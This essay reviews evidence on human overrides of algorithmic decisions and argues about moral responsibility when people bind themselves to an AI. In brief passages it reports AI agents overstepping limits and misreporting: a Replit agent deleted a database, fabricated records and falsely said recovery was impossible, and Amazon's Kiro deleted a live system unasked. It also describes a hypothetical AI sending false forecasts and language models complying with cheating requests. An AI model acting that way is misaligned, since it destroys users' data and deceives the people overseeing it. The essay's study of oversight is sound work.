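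In the other experiment, tax inspectors chose half of the country's yearly audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion, but a World Bank version of the paper gives the figure as 47%, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The algorithm's audits were also 18 percentage points less likely to be carried out. Some inspectors may have quietly overruled the algorithm by not carrying out the audits it chose, or put less effort into those they did.

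Bachas and colleagues think the result is consistent with the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. The value of a house depends largely on things an official can record, such as its size and location. But a firm that evades tax tries to keep the evidence out of the records, so an experienced inspector may know things that the data leave out.

### Meehl's broken leg

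In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the best case for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. A friend who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the formula, because the injury is a rare and decisive fact that the formula doesn't include.

The example suggests a test for when an override should help. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no decisions, gets 80% of them right, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Reversing a decision helps only if the formula is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. Before anyone learns a new fact about the case, the odds that the formula is wrong are 1 to 4. The new fact therefore justifies an override only if it is more than four times as common among the formula's wrong decisions as among its right ones. A broken leg easily passes this test,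 but a job applicant's weak handshake probably does not.

People also have to avoid mistaking ordinary cases for broken legs. Suppose 10 cases in 1,000 contain a broken leg, and the formula gets all 10 wrong. Someone who overrides only those cases corrects 10 mistakes. If they also override 50 ordinary cases on hunches that are no better than chance, they will correct about 10 more mistakes but create about 40 new ones. The decisions will then contain about 20 more mistakes than if they had never overridden the formula, even though they spotted every broken leg.

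People can apply the test more easily when they know what the formula leaves out. The child-protection workers knew that the score was not based on the new report. Their agency had deliberately kept the formula's inputs narrow, and Grimon and Mills think this helped remind workers that their own expertise mattered. If a large AI model had read the whole file, it would be harder to know what the model had missed.

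### Outcomes that nobody sees

To evaluate an override, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. A court can see whether a released defendant commits a crime, but it never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Employers likewise don't learn how the applicants they reject would have performed. If a judge detains 20 people whom an algorithm would have released, researchers cannot tell from the court's records how dangerous those 20 people were.

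The child-protection trial reduced this problem by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. The Senegalese property study used the assessors' valuations as a benchmark. The audit experiment could compare what the two sets of audits found, but could not measure how much evasion both had missed.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of the problem through a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release people after arrest without payment or require cash bail. A risk tool produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it in only a random half.

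The method relies on the two groups being alike. Suppose each contains 1,000 defendants. Nobody knows how many would behave well if released without payment, but the number should be about the same in both groups. If 600 people in the first group and 620 in the second are released without payment and behave well, then the judge must have required cash bail unnecessarily from about 20 fewer people in the second group. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in mistakes without knowing the total number of mistakes in either group.

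In the 1,891 cases, the judge disagreed with the tool about 30% of the time without seeing its recommendation and about 24% of the time after seeing it. Seeing it did not significantly change how often the judge was right. For the tool acting alone, the researchers could calculate only upper and lower limits, but these showed that it would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. When the researchers gave Llama 3 the same facts, it was also too harsh.

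Whether a harsher tool is worse overall depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against a missed offence. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried weightings of up to 100 to 1 in either direction and found no clear support for letting the tool decide alone. But they used interim data, and Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge.

In Georgia, parole officers can supervise people more or less strictly than a risk score recommends. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, compared parolees whose scores were close to a cut-off and used the random assignment of officers to estimate what would have happened under a different level of supervision. Fewer parolees reoffended within three years when officers chose stricter supervision than the score recommended, while reoffending did not change significantly when they chose looser supervision.

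Assamidanov and Powell take this as a sign that officers sometimes have information that the score doesn't reflect. But closer supervision might reduce reoffending for anyone who receives it, in which case the officers could have done as well by choosing people at random. The result for looser supervision is more interesting because it suggests that officers saved effort without causing more crime, although the study may have missed a small increase.

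### Hiring managers who overruled a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) asked whether managers should be free to overrule a job test. They studied 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to consider the rating but did not require them to follow it. Staff turnover was a serious problem for these firms, as half the workers who left did so within 99 days. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer.

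Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better rating went unhired. Their data after testing began covered 445 managers and 91,000 hires, and the average exception rate was 22% of the maximum possible. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above the average hired workers who stayed about 6% less time. The researchers did not find that these workers got more done per hour. If managers had made exceptions only when they spotted something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

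To learn about rejected applicants, the researchers looked at people whom a manager passed over in one month and hired in a later one. Green applicants in this group stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants whom managers had chosen ahead of them. They stayed only about 4% longer than yellow applicants, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is only a partial solution, since most applicants were never hired and there is no record of how they would have done. The data also did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit this error by comparing managers at the same location who faced similar applicants. They also warn that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs.

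### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm, and a few who did better

The best-known evidence against overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). The paper examined 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

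A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may predict offending just as well but care more about liberty. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Judges had detained some of those people, so their outcomes were missing. But the court's shift system assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released everyone, to estimate the share for the whole group, including the people real judges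 had detained.

By this estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. About 69% of all the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

These figures depend on the extended line. Without such a method, the share of judges who did worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumptions about the detained defendants. A more cautious version, which extended the line only to the most lenient real judge, still put the share at 87% or more.

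The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, so they had few chances to discover a decisive fact that the algorithm lacked. The report did contain some facts that the algorithm ignored, such as signs of mental illness. In a survey, the judges who did better said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The judges who did worse also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

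The Wisconsin judge made fewer unnecessary bail decisions than a similar tool would have, and may belong to the same kind of minority. That tool may also have been worse suited to its task.

### Bad averages, good individuals and self-knowledge

People can easily confuse the claims that overrides do harm on average, that some people's overrides help, and that people know whether their own overrides help.

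The evidence that overruling the algorithm made results worse on average is fairly strong for the hiring managers and the bail judges, and broader research is consistent with this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI and the two together did a task. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

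People can do better with an AI's help than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, an AI 90%, and the doctor with the AI's help 85%. The AI has helped the doctor, but more patients would have been diagnosed correctly if the doctor had always accepted its answer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen with this pattern. People who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm. In another experiment that the review describes, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice.

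MIT Sloan reports that combinations of people and AI are most likely to succeed at creating content and at tasks that people do better than AI. The child-protection workers may have been doing a task of the second kind, because they had information that the formula lacked. But Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so overrides may now do more harm on those tasks than the older experiments suggest.

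People can contribute to a decision without being able to overrule the machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone because the doctors and the models made different mistakes. An organisation could combine their answers by a fixed rule and still promise never to override the result.

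Some people's overrides can help even when overrides do harm on average. A ban on overrides would have improved the decisions of most of the bail judges but worsened those of the best 10%. A court would do better to let only that 10% overrule the algorithm, if it could identify them.

Identifying the people who overrule an algorithm well is difficult, even though the skill seems to be real. Angelova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between judges' performance in the earlier and later halves of their cases, after allowing for statistical noise. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, they could not reliably tell how good each judge was. The better judges had no more experience than the others and overruled the algorithm about as often. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, and no other background clearly mattered. In the hiring study,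 by contrast, frequent exceptions were a sign of worse decisions.

Judges cannot easily tell how skilled they are, because they never find out what the people they detained would have done. Hoffman and colleagues note that hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so the managers also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. This is indirect evidence about self-knowledge, because it concerns how hard skill is to detect rather than what people believe about their own. Still, a director who feels sure they are one of the exceptions should want a record of past overrides and their results before relying on that feeling.

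Public pressure does not seem to make judges better at choosing when to follow an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges followed more of the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct by defendants changed little. Judges may have reasons other than accuracy to follow an algorithm, and Albright suggests they do so partly to protect themselves from blame.

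### Rare disasters and public promises

These studies mostly measure accuracy in routine decisions, and even large ones can easily miss a rare disaster. Suppose an algorithm makes a catastrophic mistake once in 100,000 decisions. A trial with 4,681 cases, like the one in child protection, would have less than a 5% chance of including such a mistake. The 37,855 bail cases would have a chance of just under one in three. Yet a single such mistake could do more harm than thousands of good routine decisions prevent. Evidence that managers hire badly on a hunch is therefore not a reason to deny a trading firm like Knight Capital an off switch.

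Stopping a machine also takes a different skill from making its decisions. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish people who can only halt a system from those who choose the final answer and those who work with the system throughout. The judges and hiring managers chose the final answer, so they needed to predict better than the algorithm in the cases where they disagreed with it. Someone who can only halt a trading program has to recognise when it has gone badly wrong, but does not have to predict prices better than it does. Bail decisions are weak evidence of how well people can recognise such failures.

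The studies are even less informative about the credibility a public commitment can bring. The hiring managers had not promised to follow the test, and applicants had no reason to think they would. Because all the managers were free to make exceptions, comparing them cannot show how applicants would have behaved if a firm had publicly bound itself to hire by the ratings.

Keeping an override can also lead people to trust an AI more. Chiodo and colleagues cite research by Sele and Chugunova suggesting that people are more willing to use an AI when a human is involved in the decision, even though the human may make it less accurate.

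## Whether binding oneself removes responsibility

People who keep the power to override a machine can use it badly, as most of the bail judges did, and take the blame. People who give that power up sometimes claim that nobody can blame them at all. Kyle Kistner had something like this in mind when he said bZx's founders would be able to tell regulators that there was nothing they could do. The argument has three steps:

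1. People are responsible only for what they control.
2. Someone who has promised never to override a machine has no control at the moment it does harm.
3. That person is therefore not responsible for the harm.

This argument is about moral responsibility. Legal liability often doesn't require control, as when British law makes a car's insurer pay for a crash that the car's software caused.

Even as a moral argument, it uses "control" in two senses. People are plausibly responsible only for what they control at some time, but that time can be before the harm. Someone who lights a fuse, for example, is responsible for the explosion even if nobody could have put the fuse out. The conclusion follows only if responsibility requires control at the moment of the harm, and in most no-override arrangements the person has control even then.

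### Promises that people can still break

The hypothetical Californian water company promised never to change the amounts of water an AI gave each farm. On the fourth day of an almond grower's nine-day cut-off, a manager sees that the trees are dying. If breaking the promise costs the company $50,000, the manager can still open the valve and save most of $200,000 worth of trees. "I couldn't intervene" would then mean only that intervening was expensive. The manager also faces the same choice on each of the five remaining days, and could warn the grower or send water by tanker without overriding the AI.

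The harm done by breaking a promise may be a good reason to keep it. Opening the valve once might show every farmer in the district that managers give way to pressure, and so bring back bribery. But this reason is a justification, which accepts that the manager had a choice and defends that choice. Lack of control is an excuse, and it works however bad the harm is. A manager who offers a justification has to show that the promise protected something worth more than the trees. This becomes harder as the harm grows, and few people would accept the justification from a manager who had let a hospital run out of water.

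Some locks are real, as Tornado Cash's were, and nobody can open them at any price. The argument then needs a different answer.

### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

*Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (Agule, 2016) retells a case from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about a drunk driver called Max. Max drinks until he is barely aware of his surroundings, tries to drive home and kills a child at a crosswalk. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, control consists of the ability to respond to reasons. Max can no longer respond to reasons for stopping when he reaches the crosswalk, but hardly anyone would excuse him.

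Fischer and Ravizza explain this by tracing Max's responsibility for the death to an earlier choice he controlled. Max must have been able to respond to reasons when he chose to drink, and it must be reasonable to expect him to have known then that drinking might lead him to act later without that ability. A person who destroys the only key to a machine can meet similar conditions if they chose freely to destroy it and should have known that the machine might later do something they would want to stop.

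Lawyers in Germany and other civil-law countries call a similar rule *actio libera in causa*, an action that is free in its cause. People who culpably disable themselves cannot use the disability as a defence for what they do next. American law does much the same by limiting the intoxication defence. Agule notes that the Model Penal Code, a template for legislatures and courts, offers that defence only to people who did not cause their own intoxication. In a Minnesota case, a hit-and-run driver blamed prescribed medicine. The state's Supreme Court held that this could excuse him only if the medicine had made him temporarily insane and he had no good reason to expect that it would.

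German judges have since narrowed their doctrine. In 1996 the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a drunk driver who had killed two officers at a border crossing. The court refused to use the doctrine to convict him of traffic offences, because getting drunk does not count as driving. But it held that he could be convicted of negligent killing without the doctrine, since getting drunk before driving was itself careless and had led to the deaths.

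This reasoning also applies to no-override arrangements. Max does something wrong after drinking until he loses control, and philosophers disagree about whether he is responsible for it as his own act or only as a result of his drinking. Someone who locked a machine against override may be asleep when it does harm. They have done nothing since locking it, so the question is how far they are responsible for the consequences of the lock.

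### Harm that nobody foresaw

Tracing requires some foresight. Vargas (2005) objected in *The Trouble with Tracing* that in many apparently good cases for it, the person could not have foreseen the later harm when making the earlier choice. His best-known example is Jeff, who at 15 makes himself rude because he thinks it will attract girls. By middle age his rudeness is automatic, and as a manager he lays off a group of employees cruelly without thinking about it. Vargas expects most people to blame Jeff, but no 15-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs. He concludes that philosophers must abandon tracing, refine the requirement of foresight, or accept that people are responsible less often than they suppose.

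Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, doubt that Jeff has really lost control of his behaviour. Even if he has, they argue, he did not need to foresee the details to be responsible, just as drunk drivers do not need to know whom they will hit. They think it is enough that at 15 he could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly because of the character he was acquiring.

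It is hard to say how specifically the harm must have been foreseeable. As in a negligence case, it seems enough that the water company could have foreseen some farm getting too little water. But the company could also have foreseen that the AI might harm someone in some way, and if that were enough, people would be responsible for every freak result of anything risky they did.

AI makes this harder because a learning system can do harm of a kind its owner never considered. The water company's AI might also answer farmers' emails and learn that farmers use less water when they expect a drought. If it then starts sending false forecasts, a farmer who believes one might sell her land at a loss. Someone who foresaw only that the AI might give a farm too little water would not have foreseen this loss.

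Matthias based his responsibility gap on such unpredictability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises him as arguing that society must either ban these machines or accept that no one is responsible for what they do. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow made a parallel argument about weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon killed surrendering soldiers, its programmers might have warned that it could make mistakes, the officer who sent it would not have chosen the target, and nobody could meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow considered holding the officer responsible for accepting the risk, as with artillery that sometimes misses, but he thought this became less fair the more the weapon really chose for itself. Since he believed a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths, he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

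Owners who can switch a machine off learn from its first surprise, so they have no excuse for letting it do the same thing again. People under a no-override arrangement learn the same lesson but cannot act on it. Responsibility could be even harder to assign when an AI has no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which people still trust an AI to settle their disputes after its owner has gone, and suggests finding ways to hold the AI itself accountable.

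### Answering for the risk

Several critics of tracing, including Matt King, think it is unnecessary because Max can be held responsible for the risk he took. As Agule explains their view, getting that drunk creates a risk to other people that is usually unwarranted. Max was reckless if he knew about the risk and negligent if he should have known but didn't. He is to blame for taking it even if he could not have foreseen the exact accident.

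The less people know about what an AI may do, the more reason they have to keep a way of stopping it. An ordinary operator can offer the AI's unpredictability as an excuse, but it counts against someone who gave up the override, because they made sure they couldn't stop the AI once they found out what it would do.

For example, the water company's engineers might estimate a 1 in 50 chance each year that the AI will ruin a crop worth $200,000, an average loss of $4,000 a year. If the company could have prevented most of that loss by paying an independent engineer $500 a year to handle emergencies, it was careless to promise that nobody would intervene, and just as careless in the years when no trees died. If the engineers cannot estimate the chance at all, the company will find it hard to show that the risk was worth taking.

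This does not fully settle the case of the false forecasts. The company may be to blame for taking a risk it did not understand, but the farmer will want to know who is to blame for the loss of her land, and the critics of tracing also limit responsibility to foreseeable consequences. But what people can be expected to foresee changes over time. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how a Replit coding agent wiped a customer's database in 2025, invented more than 4,000 user records and wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. After reports like this, a company that gives an AI agent irrevocable powers can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the agent misleading somebody.

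People can also agree in advance to answer for what they cannot foresee. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener argues that people can make themselves answerable for an AI's harm by declaring that they are, much as they give consent by saying so. He denies that they can take on blame and punishment this way. A director who announces that nobody will override an AI could also declare who will answer for its mistakes. That would help with accountability but leave open whether anyone deserved blame.

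### When binding oneself was the right choice

Some people have good reasons for giving up control and are then unlucky. Agule gives the example of a patient who urgently needs surgery, wakes up still drugged and insults the nurses. The patient accepted the anaesthetic knowing there was a good chance of behaving badly afterwards, so tracing would make the patient responsible for the insults. Agule thinks this result is wrong because a bad consequence can only increase blame that a person already deserves. The patient should apologise but was not wrong to have the operation.

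A defender of tracing could reply that responsibility only makes blame possible, and that a good enough reason for the earlier choice removes the blame. On either view, whether the patient deserves blame depends on whether the earlier choice was justified. The same would be true of a water company that had a serious bribery problem, tested its AI thoroughly and had no safer way to win farmers' trust. If trees still died, the company should compensate the grower, but its managers might not deserve blame.

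Gregory Kavka described a harder case in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). A country may be able to prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against the attacker's cities. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people for no benefit. It also seems wrong to intend an act one knows is wrong. Yet because the intention might prevent the war, it can seem right to bind oneself to an act that would be wrong to perform.

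Leaders who believe that retaliation is wrong may be unable to sincerely intend it. They could instead build a machine that retaliates automatically and nobody can stop. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10% without the machine and 1% with it, and that the attack and the retaliation would each kill 10 million people. The machine reduces the expected number of deaths from 1 million to 200,000. But it might also launch by mistake. If a mistaken launch would kill 10 million people, the chance of one must be below 8% for the machine to save lives on average. If the other side would fire back and kill another 10 million, the chance must be below 4%.

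Philosophers have answered Kavka in several ways:

- **The leaders should bluff.** They can threaten retaliation without intending it. But this works only if nobody discovers the bluff, and the officers who would have to launch the missiles must still be ready to do so.
- **The intention is wrong too.** John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez held that nobody may intend to kill innocent people, whatever the threat prevents. This is consistent, but it could leave a country open to an attack that a threat would have stopped.
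- **Carrying out the threat is rational.** David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to act on it. Taken as moral advice, this would approve of killing millions of people after the threat had already failed.
- **The intention and the act need separate judgements.** Kavka himself thought that the intention could be right because of its effect on the enemy, while the act remained wrong.

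Kavka's answer fits machines best, because people build the machine and no one has to decide to fire it. But it does not free the leaders from responsibility for the deaths. Agule's patient did not need to insult anyone to have the operation, whereas the leaders' threat works only because the machine would kill people who never agreed to the risk. Having given up the power to stop the machine would not excuse the leaders. To defend themselves, they would have to justify building it despite the chance of a false alarm, and show that no less terrible threat was available.

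Less dramatic promises can create the same conflict. A university might let a program fail every student who submits an essay late, with no appeals, because a rule without exceptions makes late essays rare. Even if the rule does more good than harm, it could still be wrong to fail a student who was in hospital.

### Blaming the person nearest the machine

People can also make the opposite mistake of blaming someone who had very little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

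In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Police said she had been streaming a television programme, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But she had not designed the software, and Uber had decided to put one person in the car instead of two.

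Medsker and Virmani see an Amazon outage in December 2025 as an example of a crumple zone. Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, was supposed to fix a fault in a service that tracks customers' costs. Without asking anyone, it deleted the live system to rebuild it, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon called this user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer had no way to interrupt Kiro. They add that Amazon required two people to approve such changes when humans made them, but had never extended the rule to AI agents.

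They are right about the moment of the deletion, but somebody had set the permissions earlier. Responsibility traces back to whoever set them and whoever left Kiro out of the approval rule. That may include the engineer, several managers, or both.

According to Medsker and Virmani, genuine oversight requires enough information about what the machine is doing, enough time to assess it, and the authority to refuse, which the system itself must enforce. These are also good tests of whether it is fair to blame an operator. If the charity's director promises never to override the AI's ranking, the junior employee who sends out the money has no authority to refuse. The argument from lack of control correctly explains why it would be a mistake to blame that employee for a bad grant, but it does not excuse the director, who lacks control only because of the promise.

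Chiodo and colleagues also warn against using humans as scapegoats. They argue that responsibility becomes harder to assign when a person and an AI pass work back and forth many times. A strict no-override arrangement is simpler in this respect, because people make all their choices before the AI starts.

On the website of the Modern War Institute, the management professor Michael Santoro makes a similar case about military AI. He thinks the most important human decisions come before deployment, when people decide how to balance the risk of missing a threat against the risk of killing civilians. He would hold everyone in the chain accountable to different degrees, so that an engineer who ignored a known fault would bear more responsibility than one who followed established procedures in good faith. This is a partial answer to Sparrow, who looked for one person to bear the full responsibility.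 But if everyone acted in good faith and the weapon still killed the wrong people, each share of the blame might be so small that the responsibility gap would return.

### How people blame those who delegate

Experiments can show whom people blame when someone hands over a decision, but not whom they should blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had students in Zurich play a game in groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points equally, with 5 for each player, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for the two recipients. In some versions, A could also leave the choice to B, or to a computerised die with a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division. One recipient could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

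| What happened | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the unfair division (B was the alternative) | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A left it to B, who chose the unfair division | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A chose the unfair division (the die was the alternative) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A left it to the die, which chose the unfair division | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A left it to the die, which chose the fair division | 0.56 | 0.27 |

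Delegating to B removed more than two-thirds of A's punishment, and players delegated more often when recipients could punish (56%) than when nobody could (17%). Delegating also earned A the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for dividing the points fairly and 4.73 for dividing them unfairly. When another group played ten rounds, recipients did not learn to punish delegators more.

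The die is closer to a no-override arrangement, because the player hands the decision to something that nobody can sensibly punish. Using the die reduced punishment by only about a third. Some reduction seems fair, since taking a 40% chance of an unfair result is not as bad as choosing one. But recipients took over five times as many points from A when the die gave an unfair result as when it gave a fair one, although A had done the same thing. If people are responsible for the risks they take, this difference is hard to justify as blame.

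Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, compared delegating to a person with delegating to an algorithm. Each of 149 participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's payment. The agent was another participant for about half of them and an equally accurate algorithm for the rest. The person affected could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

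When the result was bad, participants gave an average of 8.53 units to decision-makers who had relied on their own work and 12.96 to those who had relied on the algorithm. With a human agent the figures were 7.29 and 8.26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment. The evidence is fairly weak, because the result for the algorithm only just reached statistical significance and the researchers tested each difference separately instead of comparing the two. Participants also did not exploit the advantage, as they were not significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm.

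The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether delegating to a person reduces blame. One possible reason is that Bartling and Fischbacher's player B chose to be unfair, whereas Feier and colleagues' human agents got a puzzle wrong. Recipients may shift blame more readily to someone who meant to take their money than to someone who made a mistake.

### Whether AI dilutes the blame

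*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people also held selfish decision-makers more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice rather than a human's. The difference was only about two points, and it did not affect how much people punished the decision-makers.

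Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found that people held a human reviewer less responsible, and the AI more responsible, as the AI's role grew. They asked 300 adults to read about a legal recommendation that had gone wrong because it gave too little weight to mitigating facts. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the reviewer's responsibility at an average of 5.56 when the AI had only searched documents, 4.44 when it had drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could revise, and 3.87 when it had done most of the analysis. Their rating of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

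Liu and Li acknowledge that their scenarios changed the reviewer's authority along with the AI's role, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. If readers blamed the reviewer less because the reviewer could do less, they were applying the same principle that protects people from becoming moral crumple zones. The experiment did not test how readers would judge a reviewer who had asked for the smaller role.

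Blame also depends on what people believe about the AI. In the three studies reported in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found that people blamed an AI more if they thought it had a humanlike mind, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) suggests that people may assign less causal responsibility to AI because they see it as less autonomous than a human. That paper presents its results as running counter to the responsibility gap. The results show that people still blame humans for what AI does, which is compatible with Matthias and Sparrow's argument that such blame would be unfair.

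### Cheating through a machine

Delegating to a machine can also change what people are willing to do. In an experiment by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned between 1 and 6 cents for each, depending on the number they reported. About 95% of those who reported the numbers themselves were honest. The others had to give instructions to a machine that reported for them:

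| How people instructed the machine | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples for it to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, delegating was optional. Among those who delegated, the results were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people do not have to tell the machine to lie. But when the researchers asked a separate group what machines trained on each set of examples would do, the most common answers were accurate. Someone who turns the dial to profit cannot predict every number the machine will report but has good reason to expect false ones. Fischer and Tognazzini think tracing requires this general kind of foresight.

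In the same research, human agents carried out between about 25% and 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while language models carried out between about 60% and 95%. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But a human subordinate who refuses to cheat is a safeguard, and an organisation gives up that safeguard when it promises to carry out a machine's decisions without question.

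### When jurors cannot blame the AI

Laws like California's AB 316 stop defendants from blaming an AI that acted on its own, but people who would have blamed the AI might not shift that blame to the company that deployed it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four cases. In one of the four, criminals cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and used it to fake her kidnapping. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. They then divided it again after learning that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault.

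At first, 36% of participants assigned some of the fault to the AI. When they could no longer do so, part of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed it, depending on how the researchers calculated the figure. The user may deserve more blame if the AI was following the user's instructions. It is harder to see why a juror should blame the victim more after learning that the AI can't be sued.

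A small change in the victim's share of the fault can greatly affect the award. If jurors find a victim who lost $100,000 to be 5% at fault rather than 0%, most American states would reduce the award to $95,000, but a few would reduce it to nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI liable for the victim's whole award, even if others share the fault. This rule would not restore any money cut from the award because jurors shifted the AI's share of the fault to the victim.

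## When binding oneself works better than keeping discretion

People who give up the power to override an AI have a better defence if doing so was reasonable. Giving it up can work better than keeping it because it changes how other people behave, or because it stops a biased person from overriding the AI's good decisions. It can also prevent people from correcting a terrible decision. One can compare these effects with simple arithmetic, although organisations rarely know the exact numbers.

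### Plans that people will want to abandon

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government's plans can be time-inconsistent, meaning that it will later want to abandon them, even when it shares the public's goals and knows exactly what its policies will do.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody lived there, so it announces that it will not build flood defences. But if people build houses there, protecting them becomes better than letting them flood. Builders can predict this, so they build the houses and the government then builds the defences. The government chose the best available action at every step and still ended up with the result it wanted to avoid.

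This happens because builders act on what they expect the government to do later. Kydland and Prescott contrast such situations with a game against nature. An engineer who adjusts a dam's gates every day can safely do whatever looks best that day, because the river's flow does not depend on what anyone expects the engineer to do.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out the costs for a central bank. In their model inflation is harmful, but inflation that people did not expect brings some benefit, such as lower unemployment. With simple numbers, the cost to society in a year might be ½π² − 4(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation in per cent and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. There are three possible outcomes:

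- **Discretion.** Once people have formed their expectations, the bank does best to choose 4% inflation. People foresee this and expect 4%, so nobody is surprised and the cost is ½ × 16 = 8.
- **A binding rule of zero inflation.** People expect zero and get zero, so the cost is 0.
- **Cheating.** People expect zero and the bank chooses 4%. The cost is 8 − 16 = −8, which is a gain.

The bank would most like to cheat, but people who understand its incentives will not keep expecting zero inflation. A bank that is free to cheat therefore ends up with the worst of the three results.

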